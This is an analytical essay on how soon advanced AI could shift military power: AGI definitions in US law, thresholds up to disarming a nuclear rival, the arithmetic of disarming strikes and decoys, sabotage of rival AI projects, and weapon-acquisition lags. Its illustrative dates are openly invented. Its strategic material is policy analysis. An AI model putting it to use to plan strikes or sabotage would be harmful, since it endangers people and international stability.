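The US defence department has a body that could settle on a definition of AGI. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, the U.S. Congress told the department to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it. The committee must analyse forecasts of technologies that could enable AGI, assess rivals' pursuit of AGI, and study how advanced AI would affect military commanders. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *119 S2604 IS* (2025), would have called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

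The act uses the term artificial general intelligence but does not define it. As of late 2026, there is no known public report of the committee adopting a definition, though it may have done so without announcing it. Its findings are due to Congress by January 31, 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part.

Official language has become less useful for recognising a milestone. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the order applies the new term to the technologies the law already called AI. The Pentagon's AI office changed its name in November, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its existing programmes continue unchanged.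 Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). The order's definition covers systems the US military fielded years ago, so a forecast has to specify what a system must be able to do to count as the milestone.

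## What counts as a decisive advantage, and whether nuclear weapons prevent it

The predicted date of a shift in military power depends as much on how the shift is defined as on which AI milestone the forecast starts from. Suppose two analysts agree that AI will be running weapons research by 2034. One predicts that by 2036 China will be able to keep American ships away from Taiwan. The other predicts that no country will ever be able to disarm China. Both could be right, because keeping ships away from one island is much easier than destroying a great power's nuclear weapons.

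### Three thresholds

The lowest threshold is a local edge, meaning superiority in one place or one kind of operation. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon cites Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer the disputed territory of Nagorno-Karabakh. He thinks the first states to exploit AGI on the battlefield might make similar gains. Better targeting, for instance, could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan.

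The next threshold is conventional dominance, the ability to defeat a rival's non-nuclear forces while its nuclear deterrent still works. The highest threshold is the ability to disarm a nuclear rival. Only this would give a state a decisive military advantage over another nuclear power on every issue, including that power's survival.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a similar distinction between "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, and a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at one state's mercy. Its examples of subnuclear weapons include advanced drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A strategic monopoly might come from sensors that make the ocean "transparent", AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that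 stops any retaliation. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, because a state that could shut down its rival's power grid might still be unable to defeat its army.

The dates below are invented, and assume that AI starts running weapons research in 2034.

| Threshold | What the leader can do | What could still stop it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local edge | Win one kind of operation, such as clearing ships from a strait | A specific countermeasure | 2036 |
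| Conventional dominance | Defeat the rival's non-nuclear forces | The rival's nuclear weapons | 2043 |
| Disarming a nuclear rival | Destroy or intercept nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons | A few surviving warheads | None |

The lag, L, is two years for the first threshold and nine for the second. It has no value for the third.

A RAND study by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) gives one reason to expect a long wait between a better model and conventional dominance. It examines how AI could affect four competitions in warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the study's treatment of quantity uses the Lanchester square law, a simple model of attrition:

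fighting strength = quality × (number of units)²

A force of 300 aircraft, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000. A force of 950 cheaper drones has a strength of 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. The study estimates that a robotic fighter would cost about a fifth as much as a crewed Chinese J-20, which would make the larger force affordable. If this is right, a state with better AI but fewer factories might not dominate its rivals.

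The result depends on how large a gap in quality AI could create. The study takes nine to one, the advantage of German jets over American propeller fighters in 1945, as about the most that one side could have over a sophisticated rival. If superintelligence made one side's aircraft 100 times as lethal, the other side would need ten times as many. Even if each of those aircraft cost a fifth as much, the larger fleet would cost twice as much in total.

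Conventional dominance would also matter more in some disputes than in others. Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength mattered most. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can keep bidding, so the outcome depends partly on which side cares more. If state X sank state Y's fleet near a distant island, Y might accept the loss, but it would have far more reason to threaten nuclear use if X's army approached Y's capital.

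### What a disarming strike needs

Aschenbrenner thinks a state with superintelligence could probably disarm a nuclear rival. To do that with physical weapons, the attacker would have to find and keep track of its targets, which might include submarines at sea, missile launchers on trucks, bombers that can take off or disperse, and bombs in buried stores. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves ten kilometres in 15 minutes, so a location that was accurate when the attacker fired could be useless when its missile arrived.

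The attacker would then have to destroy the targets almost simultaneously. If it sank only half of the rival's submarines at first, the rival could fire from the rest. Missile defences would have to intercept any missiles launched by the surviving forces.

The attacker needs near-perfect success because the rival can do unacceptable harm with only a few warheads. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads that are hard to find, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, two survive. The table shows how the result changes with the attacker's success rate, assuming each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

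| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.97 percent per warhead.

In practice the attempts would not be independent, because warheads travel together. If ten submarines carried 20 warheads each and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of sinking each submarine, an average of two warheads would survive. But there would be about a 90 percent chance that no warheads survived and a 10 percent chance that 20 or more did. Errors in intelligence can be worse. If the rival had an eleventh submarine that the attacker did not know about, another 20 warheads would survive however well the rest of the plan worked.

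Missile defence would make the task easier, because the attacker could combine two very good systems instead of relying on a nearly perfect strike. If the defence stopped 90 percent of the surviving warheads, a strike that destroyed 99 percent of the arsenal would protect the attacker as well as one that destroyed 99.9 percent without missile defence.

An attacker would also need to know how well its capabilities would work. It could practise tracking its own submarines and fire missiles at dummy launchers, but it could not rehearse the whole operation against a rival that was trying to survive. A simulation might give a success rate of 99.97 percent, but that figure would be only as reliable as the assumptions about how many submarines the rival had and what its crews would do.

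### Why countermeasures may preserve deterrence

Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to enable either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. A strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and he cannot see how even an AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success without a realistic test. A rival could also respond in many ways, some of them cheap, even without an AGI of its own.

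Decoys are the simplest example. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and builds 900 dummies that its enemy cannot tell from the real ones. An attacker with 500 missiles would expect to miss half of the real launchers, even if it knew the exact location of all 1,000 objects.

Fearon passes on a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of foreign anti-submarine forces. A country could counter missile defences with hypersonic missiles or orbital weapons that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether by hiding small nuclear devices in the attacker's country or on the seabed. Poseidon is a partial precedent. It is a long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia developed, apparently in part because it worried about American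 missile defence.

A cyberattack might disable nuclear forces without destroying them. Fearon answers that governments could better isolate nuclear command from outside networks, and that the attacker would still have to follow up with a physical strike or overthrow the government before the system recovered. An attacker worried about cyberattacks also could not rule out that the rival had tampered with the attacker's own weapons and communications.

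These arguments make a disarming strike look very difficult, but the countermeasures carry their own risks. Nuclear devices hidden in foreign cities would be much more dangerous in peacetime than missiles at home, because someone might find, steal or accidentally detonate them. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore a deterrent could bring new dangers. Some of these efforts might preserve the balance of power while making nuclear war more likely.

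### Hiding against finding

Whether AI helps the finder or the hider more is perhaps the most important technical question for the highest threshold. AI could help a finder combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals into a single picture faster than human analysts can. But Heitzenrater and colleagues doubt that this will reduce the fog of war, and think AI might increase it.

ScienceBlog reports that the study describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception continuously. Such a system could direct decoys, broadcast fake radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead, and reveal some real units to add to the confusion. An earlier article in War on the Rocks used the term for automated planners that make the enemy's information less reliable. AI could make military deception routine. Armies have practised it for centuries, but success has often depended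 on a few talented amateurs.

The study also draws on the theory of computation. Combining reports from many sensors into one coherent picture is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. If each of 20 sensor reports might come from a real launcher or a decoy, there are about a million possible combinations (2²⁰). With 40 reports, there are about a trillion. A superintelligence would face the same growth, and it could not analyse information that its sensors had never collected.

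This does not prove that hiders will win. Computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, and an army that locates 90 percent of its enemy's tanks can win a battle without finding the rest. But a disarming strike could fail if it misses 10 percent of the enemy's nuclear weapons. The argument that hiders will win is therefore stronger at the highest threshold than at the other two.

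Chinese forces are already practising both sides of this competition. Defense One (2025) reports that in August 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills, so pilots had to tell them apart. A Chinese study the following year proposed a way for underwater drones to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. A decoy that works now may fail against the next generation of sensors, so hiders have to keep improving too.

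AI might also help cyber defence in the long run. The RAND study suggests that AI could help people write software with far fewer flaws, which would leave attackers with less to exploit. But armed forces keep old software for many years, so attackers with AI might have an advantage until defenders replace or repair it. Attackers would also target the AI that guards a network.

The study and Fearon's chapter are not fully independent evidence. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the study, had already written a book arguing that AI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike possible, and Fearon relies on that book for his point about combining sensor data.

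### The case that deterrence could fail

Fearon doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence, since people cannot yet conceive of it, and prefers to ask what it could not do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as was true of viruses before modern medicine. They think people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

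The objection is a good reason not to set the probability at zero, but it is no basis for any particular probability or date. A superintelligence advising the defender might also think of things that nobody has imagined. Fearon worries that if analysts may assume any ability that physics allows, they can always invent a new threat to defeat each new defence. He concedes that he would not know what to do if an AGI could control the minds of the people who run a nuclear force.

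A more specific argument against Fearon is that countermeasures take time and protect a country only once it has fielded them. Suppose X becomes able to track all of Y's mobile launchers in 2038. Y discovers this in 2039 and needs two years to build decoys, so its launchers are vulnerable until 2041. Three years would be long enough for X to act if it could also neutralize Y's submarines. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, which would make several such advances at about the same time more likely.

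Y could reduce this danger by building decoys before it knew it needed them. It could also order its forces to launch as soon as they detected an attack, which would be quick to do but would raise the risk of accidental war. The danger therefore depends largely on whether governments prepare before a breakthrough or wait for proof of one.

X might also be able to coerce Y without attacking. Y would face the same uncertainty that should discourage X from striking, because Y cannot test its deterrent against an attack planned by superintelligence. If X claimed that it could destroy all of Y's weapons, Y's leaders might give way over a minor issue rather than risk finding out whether the claim was true. They would be much less likely to surrender their independence because of a claim that X could not prove.

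### How rivals change the date

Katzke and Futerman name three conditions that would have to hold for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to leap forward very quickly instead of improving gradually, rivals would have to fail to stop the project before the leap, and superintelligence would have to undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. They treat these conditions as the assumptions behind the argument for racing, without claiming that they will hold, and try to show that racing would be dangerous if they were true.

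The second condition is easy to overlook. Y can use the years X spends turning superintelligence into weapons to respond, and Y's response could change different parts of the calculation.

Countermeasures such as decoys and better-protected networks shorten X's window of advantage, or keep it from opening at all if Y fields them first.

The more warheads Y has, the more reliably X must destroy each one to have the same chance of destroying them all. In the earlier example, X had an 82 percent chance of destroying all 200 warheads if its success rate was 99.9 percent for each one. If Y doubled its arsenal to 400 equally well-hidden warheads, X's chance would fall to 67 percent. At a success rate of 99 percent, it would fall from 13 percent to about 2 percent. New warheads and launchers take years to produce, so Y benefits most if it starts early. Katzke and Futerman note that China has been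 building up its nuclear forces, though a build-up can have causes other than AI.

Sabotage delays the milestone itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states can already disrupt one another's AI projects, by methods ranging from covertly degrading a model during training to bombing a data centre. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If X led Y by two years and sabotage delayed X by 18 months, its lead would shrink to six months, provided Y's project continued undisturbed.

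Y could also go to war. Katzke and Futerman think it might prefer a limited attack on data centres and chip factories to permanent insecurity, especially if it used cyber or conventional weapons and expected X not to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb, but did not do so. The episode is therefore better evidence that governments consider such attacks than that they carry them out.

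Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's project, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that clear signs of an intelligence explosion could make an attack much more likely.

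### A crisis before the advantage

Karl Mueller warns that Y might launch such an attack because it wrongly believed that X was close to a decisive advantage. He assumes that armed forces would need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely. If Y's leaders thought a few months would be enough, they might attack years before X had gained anything.

Predd and colleagues found some support for this in RAND's crisis exercises, where participants' beliefs about a first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that could destabilise relations with China.

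States might also be less afraid than this argument implies. Mueller notes that China could choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first and expecting to steal their methods and use the technology better. It would then have little reason to attack and much to gain from espionage. He also expects leaders to avoid major wars because the losses would be so obvious. He worries more about small, covert attacks, because a state that hopes to escape blame is hard to deter and minor sabotage could escalate.

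He advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. That may be difficult in the United States, because companies there influence how people see AGI more than the government does, and they can attract investment by describing it as transformative.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a broader response called AGI Rideout, based partly on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. It would also develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as those forces changed. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favours resilience, restraint and reassurance over the threats of attack on which MAIM depends.

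If Rideout worked, it would affect the date of a shift in military power more than the date of AGI. A rival might still reach AGI in 2032, but its new weapons would face forces prepared for them, and its advantage would be shorter or would never arise. The rival could adopt the same strategy to protect itself from the United States. Resilience also costs money and may slow down the companies that provide it, and governments would have to pay for it before they knew whether the threat was real.

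X may never reach the highest threshold. It would have to overcome Y's submarines, launchers, decoys and unconventional delivery methods all at once, and know that it had succeeded. If Y keeps adapting fast enough, X will not manage this even after decades with superintelligence. A forecast for this threshold should therefore include a probability that X never reaches it. The same forecaster could still expect X to gain a local edge within a few years of AGI, and perhaps conventional dominance later.

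## The stages between a working model and usable combat power

Even a local military advantage requires more than a new AI model. A stage-lag model splits the military lag, L, into steps such as testing and production, and gives each a duration. This helps show where two forecasters disagree. For example, one may expect production to be slow, while the other expects generals to resist change.

### The five stages

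Suppose a company finishes a model that can spot camouflaged artillery in drone video far better than any human analyst. An army may have to go through up to five stages to use it.

The first stage is to adapt and authorise the model. Engineers connect it to military data and make it run on secure networks. Officials and the company agree on what the military may use it for, and an official signs an authorisation to operate, the formal permission to run software on a US military network.

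If the army wants the model to guide a weapon, engineers also have to design either a new weapon or the parts that fit the model into an old one. Testing then has to show that the system finds real guns even when an enemy is trying to fool it. In production, factories make the equipment in useful numbers. During training and reorganisation, crews learn to use the system, commanders work out new tactics, and the army may create or disband whole units.

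Some uses skip stages. Software for analysts, for instance, needs no weapon design or production.

### How the times combine

When one step cannot start until another ends, their durations add up. If testing takes two years and the factory then needs another two, the equipment is ready after four years.

When an army needs several steps but can carry them out at the same time, together they take only as long as the slowest one. If one company spends three years building drones while another spends two years building their launchers, the complete system is ready after three years.

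When there are several routes to the same goal, L is the length of the shortest route that is good enough. Suppose a cyberattack could disable a rival's air defences after two years of preparation, and new missiles could destroy them after ten. If either would be enough, L is two years. L is ten years if the cyberattack would leave too many radars working, or if the plan needs both.

The same rules apply to a whole armed force:

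time for a route = adaptation or design + testing + production + training and reorganisation

L = the shortest time among the routes that are good enough

### Three routes

The durations below are invented. They are for three ways a large armed force might use a new model, with each stage finishing before the next begins.

| Route | Adaptation or design | Testing | Production | Training and reorganisation | Total |
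|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only, such as cyber operations or planning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 years |
| Upgrades to existing forces | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 years |
| New weapons and reorganised forces | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 20 years |

Adaptation and design share a column because the army can do them at the same time. In the third route, adapting the model might take one year, but designing the weapon takes four, so the stage takes four years.

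If the model exists in 2030, the military date, M, is 2032, 2038 or 2050. The three lags average ten years, but no route takes ten years, so a forecaster who quotes the average describes an outcome that cannot happen in the example.

Which date applies depends on the threshold. Better planning software might be enough to gain a local advantage. Conventional dominance over a great power would probably require upgrading much of the force, and perhaps new weapons. People who disagree about M by 18 years might therefore accept every number in the table and disagree only about whether software is enough.

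The totals would be lower if stages overlapped. If units on the new-weapons route could do all their training during production, the two stages would together take seven years instead of twelve, and the whole route would take 15. Full overlap is unrealistic because crews need some of the new weapons to train with. An army could also start production before testing ended, but it might then have to rebuild or scrap whatever failed the tests.

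### How long weapons take

The best figures for the new-weapons route come from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. For 75 of the Pentagon's largest weapon programmes, the assessment gives the time from programme start to initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it.

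| Programmes | Number | Average time to initial capability |
|---|---|---|
| Already there | 43 | 132 months (11 years) |
| Not there yet, with a published date | 17 | 149 months (about 12 and a half years), expected |
| No date reported, or a classified one | 15 | Unknown |

On the new-weapons route, design and testing take eight years, so an initial capability after 11 years would come three years into production. These records support roughly the first half of the 20-year total. The averages don't measure the other nine years, which are for building weapons in militarily significant numbers and reorganising the force around them. Someone who thinks a few squadrons of a new aircraft would be enough could reasonably use a lag of 11 or 12 years.

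The averages may be too low because they leave out programmes that never deliver. GAO describes three recent failures. The Army cancelled its M-10 Booker armoured vehicle after more than seven years of development, and the Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two after more than five years. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a new control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion. Published dates also tend to slip. Of 32 programmes that GAO examined closely, two officially delayed their initial capability by about a year or more, and another eight postponed tests or reviews that must happen before initial capability.

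For many AI-designed weapons, though, the averages could be much too high. The programmes include aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, and the Pentagon ran them in peacetime. A small drone has far fewer parts, and a government expecting war would probably accept more risk.

Technical readiness makes a large difference to how long a programme takes. The Pentagon has a faster procedure for programmes it intends to complete within five years, but 18 of the 40 that entered it between 2018 and 2025 relied on immature technology. The F-15EX, an updated version of a fighter in service since the 1970s, started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. On the upgrade route in the example, the army finishes production within the same five years. That is optimistic for an aircraft, because full-rate production means only that the factory is working at its planned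 pace, but it may be fair for a kit of sensors and processors.

Advanced AI's most impressive designs might depend on materials or engines that nobody has used before. These designs would start the testing stage with the same handicap as the 18 programmes.

A single late component can also delay production. Some weapon parts take two to five years to procure, produce and deliver, according to Adarryl Roberts, chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the US armed forces (MeriTalk, *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*, 2026). If a missile has 1,000 parts and 999 arrive within a year, the factory cannot finish it until the last one comes. Stockpiles can remove this delay, but only for parts that someone knew to order in advance.

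Even finished equipment may add nothing to combat power. GAO reports that thousands of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System headsets, which display information in front of a soldier's eyes, are going into storage. It also says the Pentagon often measures success by money spent instead of capability delivered.

### Faster hardware

Small drones can be produced much more quickly. In early 2026 the US Army began issuing "launched effects", small drones and similar devices that soldiers launch from aircraft, vehicles or the ground. By late November it had delivered nearly 1,500 to 11 divisions and three task forces, and it planned to supply a twelfth division in December, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

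That is less than a year for a delivery across much of the Army, compared with two years of production on the upgrade route. But the figure leaves out design and testing, and it measures the time to deliver the devices rather than to train units with them. The delivery also comes to only about 107 devices for each division or task force.

In Ukraine, the difficulty is how quickly equipment becomes outdated. Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that better technology sometimes exists before the army has finished buying the previous generation. Suppose a drone takes 18 months to get through testing, production and training, but the enemy learns to jam it 12 months after seeing the prototypes. The army would then receive a drone that no longer worked. It would do better to buy a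 simpler drone and change its software and radio every few weeks.

These drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A state could therefore change the course of a war with equipment that takes far less time to develop than a fighter or a frigate. Ryan, a retired Australian general, thinks that war has sped up modernisation in Ukraine and Russia, and that Western forces at peace have often failed to keep pace. If he is right, a lag estimated from American peacetime records would be too long for a country already at war.

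### Getting the model approved

The Pentagon spent much of 2026 trying to shorten the first stage. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself, told its AI office to make the latest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can now waive any requirement not set by law. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

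If the Pentagon met the 30-day target every time, the software route would shrink from two years to about 1.6 years, since testing and training would still take a year and a half. The target would not shorten the new-weapons route, because designing the weapon takes four years and the army gains nothing by adapting the model in one month instead of twelve.

Two news reports give some evidence of how long approval takes. In January, DefenseMirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* listed xAI among the companies whose models would be on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. On September 1, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported that the platform was expanding beyond Google's Gemini to include ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The reports are more than seven months apart. This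 rough comparison suggests that half a year is a fair guess for the adaptation stage when the supplier is new. It doesn't show that the Pentagon missed its target, because adding a new supplier takes more work than updating a model from an existing one.

Disagreements over permitted uses can take longer to resolve than technical problems. Anthropic was the first company to put its most advanced models on classified government networks, according to The Cipher Brief, and won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The January strategy ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days. In February, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

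The Trump administration ordered agencies across the government to give up Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon formally labelled the firm a supply-chain risk in March. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that a federal court in California struck down a related government action in August as unlawful retaliation, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation on September 25. In October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing and agreed to sell its models at a discount to federal, state and local agencies. Civilian offices could therefore adopt its models while the Pentagon's designation stood.

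A country may therefore have a model before its armed forces can start adapting it. The effect on L depends on the alternative models available. The Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If the best available substitute is six months behind the excluded model, the dispute lengthens L by up to six months. If a single company had a superintelligence and the others had nothing close, the dispute could lengthen L by years, or the government might try to take control of the model.

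Faster approval could also move delays into later stages. An army that skips six months of testing loses time overall if it later has to withdraw the system for a year. The January strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI that does not quite do what people intend). The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which reports GAO's findings. GAO argued that filling the posts would help the Pentagon adopt AI faster. That is plausible, since commanders may not use systems they do not trust.

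### Many users, few new units

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had 80,000 users when it launched in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By September, more than two million people had used it in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two-thirds of the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff.

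These numbers are strong evidence that armed forces don't need decades to adopt some kinds of AI. They do not show how much work people do with the platform or whether it makes units better at fighting.

Some teams report large time savings. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain describes an AI agent that cut a piece of cyber work from 100 hours to 15. His team built the agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps, in a tent alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. Another Army team took less than three months to build a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about policy.

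Both cases fit well within the two years of the software route, although the people responsible for the tools supplied the figures. The captain relies on trained enthusiasts to carry each tool from one unit to the next, so a tool that takes weeks to build may still take much longer to spread. His task force also uses the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Going from launch to regular use therefore took at most nine years, and probably less, and the AI of 2017 was much less capable than today's.

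The US armed forces have only just begun to reorganise. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up their use of drones and robots. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the services will also introduce new career paths for specialists in autonomous systems. The command would have some of the powers of a separate armed service, which according to Ryan include its own staff, budget and authority to buy equipment.

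The Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027, according to a memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). That would be only a year after the announcement. But setting up a working headquarters is a small part of the training and reorganisation for which the new-weapons route allows five years. The command would still have to recruit specialists, buy machines and persuade the existing services to change how they fight.

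The command also depends on Congress, which must pass a law to create it. Under the memo, Hegseth can delegate some existing powers if Congress does not pass the law. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes, so the administration will need Democratic votes. Funding is also uncertain. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $55 billion on autonomous systems through the group that succeeded Replicator, the Biden administration's programme to produce many more drones. UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* reports that Congress had not approved the funds by mid-October, and that a new task force was absorbing the group to prepare for the command.

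Repeated reorganisation is a reason to be cautious about official dates. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) says the January strategy was the Pentagon's third of its kind in four years. A new office can remove delays that an old one caused, but its staff need time to learn their jobs and settle who is in charge.

### Work done before the model exists

L includes only the work that remains after the AI milestone. If AGI arrives in 2035, an army that bought drones in 2028 and formed units in 2030 will already have done part of that work.

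Suppose an army on the upgrade route builds its drones early, with powerful processors and a standard connection for new software. It also completes half of the training before the model arrives. Production then adds nothing to L, and training adds a year and a half instead of three. The remaining work takes 1 + 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 4.5 years instead of eight.

The most important effect of the 2026 reforms may be to make military AI easier to upgrade. The January strategy requires systems with interchangeable parts, so that the Pentagon can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. If the new command produces a large drone force by the early 2030s, a much better model developed later could reach that force largely as a software update.

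Preparation has limits, because nobody can buy equipment for a capability they have not imagined. An army might fill its warehouses with small drones and then find that the new AI is most useful for guiding undersea vehicles. Rivals can also prepare, and if both sides save three and a half years, the military date comes earlier but the leader's window stays the same length.

A more basic obstacle is that most military AI works only with a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut, according to The Cipher Brief. It also reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contract allows access only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build those models into weapons or field equipment. In March 2026 the Army announced a project to develop AI that works without reliable communications, but the project is still at an early stage. A new model can follow the software route at a headquarters with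 a secure data centre. A drone that has to fly through jamming needs either a model small enough to run on board or better processors, so it follows the upgrade route.

### Cyber as the short route

Cyber operations are the most likely to have a lag of about two years or less, because cyber units already have computers and network connections, and their staff are used to changing tools.

Richard Danzig argues that a cyber lead would be large but perishable. His argument does not depend on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In the ChinaTalk interview, he points out that AI automates both attack and defense, so the leader gains from being early in either case.

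Tests on a practice network can show when a model becomes able to break into computers without human help, but an attacker still needs a way into the particular systems that a rival's forces depend on. If intelligence officers need five years to place a device inside an isolated command network, a cyber unit needs two years to prepare its new model, and both start when the model arrives, then L is five years, because the attack requires both. L would be two years if the officers had started at least three years before the model arrived.

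Danzig also doubts that the Pentagon would move quickly, although he recommends planning AI month by month or year by year. The United States has services for land, sea, air and space but no separate cyber service, and he thinks this leads the Pentagon to give cyber too little weight in budgets and promotions. He thinks fixing this takes determined civilian leaders working with officers who want change, because no officer can move money from one service to another. The 2026 reforms, which came after the interview, supply some of the civilian pressure he found missing, though mainly for AI in general and for drones.

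A short lag usually means a short window, because the rival can use the same route. The table below applies the earlier formula for the window (the leader's lead in models, plus the rival's lag, minus the leader's lag) to the three routes. State X is six months ahead in AI and takes the time given in the example. State Y takes either 20 percent more or 20 percent less time than State X at every stage.

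| Route | X fields it after | X's window if Y is 20% slower | X's window if Y is 20% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 2 years | 0.9 years | 0.1 years |
| Upgrades to existing forces | 8 years | 2.1 years | None: Y is ahead by 1.1 years |
| New weapons and reorganised forces | 20 years | 4.5 years | None: Y is ahead by 3.5 years |

On the software route, X reaches usable combat power first in both cases, because the stages are too short for Y's efficiency to make up for X's six-month lead. On the longer routes, the state that adopts faster gets there first, even with the older model. This agrees with Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory.

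X's cyber advantage might not last even the 11 months shown in the table for a slower Y, because Y could disconnect the affected systems or go back to radios and paper, perhaps within weeks.

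## Whether advanced AI would shorten the stages

The 20-year figure for the route to new weapons is based on people working at their usual speed. Advanced AI could do much of the thinking and writing far faster, but a two-week exercise would still take two weeks. How much L falls therefore depends on how much of each stage AI can speed up.

### Stage by stage

AI would probably change the design stage most. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes an AI weather model that ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. At the usual rate of improvement in computers, hardware alone would not have produced that gain until 2045. Engineers design many weapons with simulations of similar complexity. The paper also reports that AI predicted nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, whereas scientists had been finding about 2,500 a year. A laboratory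 still has to make a predicted compound before anyone can use it in armour.

Generous and colleagues expect AI to be especially useful where a computer can check answers easily, as in codebreaking or the design of some explosive charges. In their illustrative estimate, half a dozen mathematicians might spend a year and a million dollars on one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. The agents would be worth running even if each idea had only a tiny chance of working. However, few weapons can be tested as easily as an idea for breaking a code.

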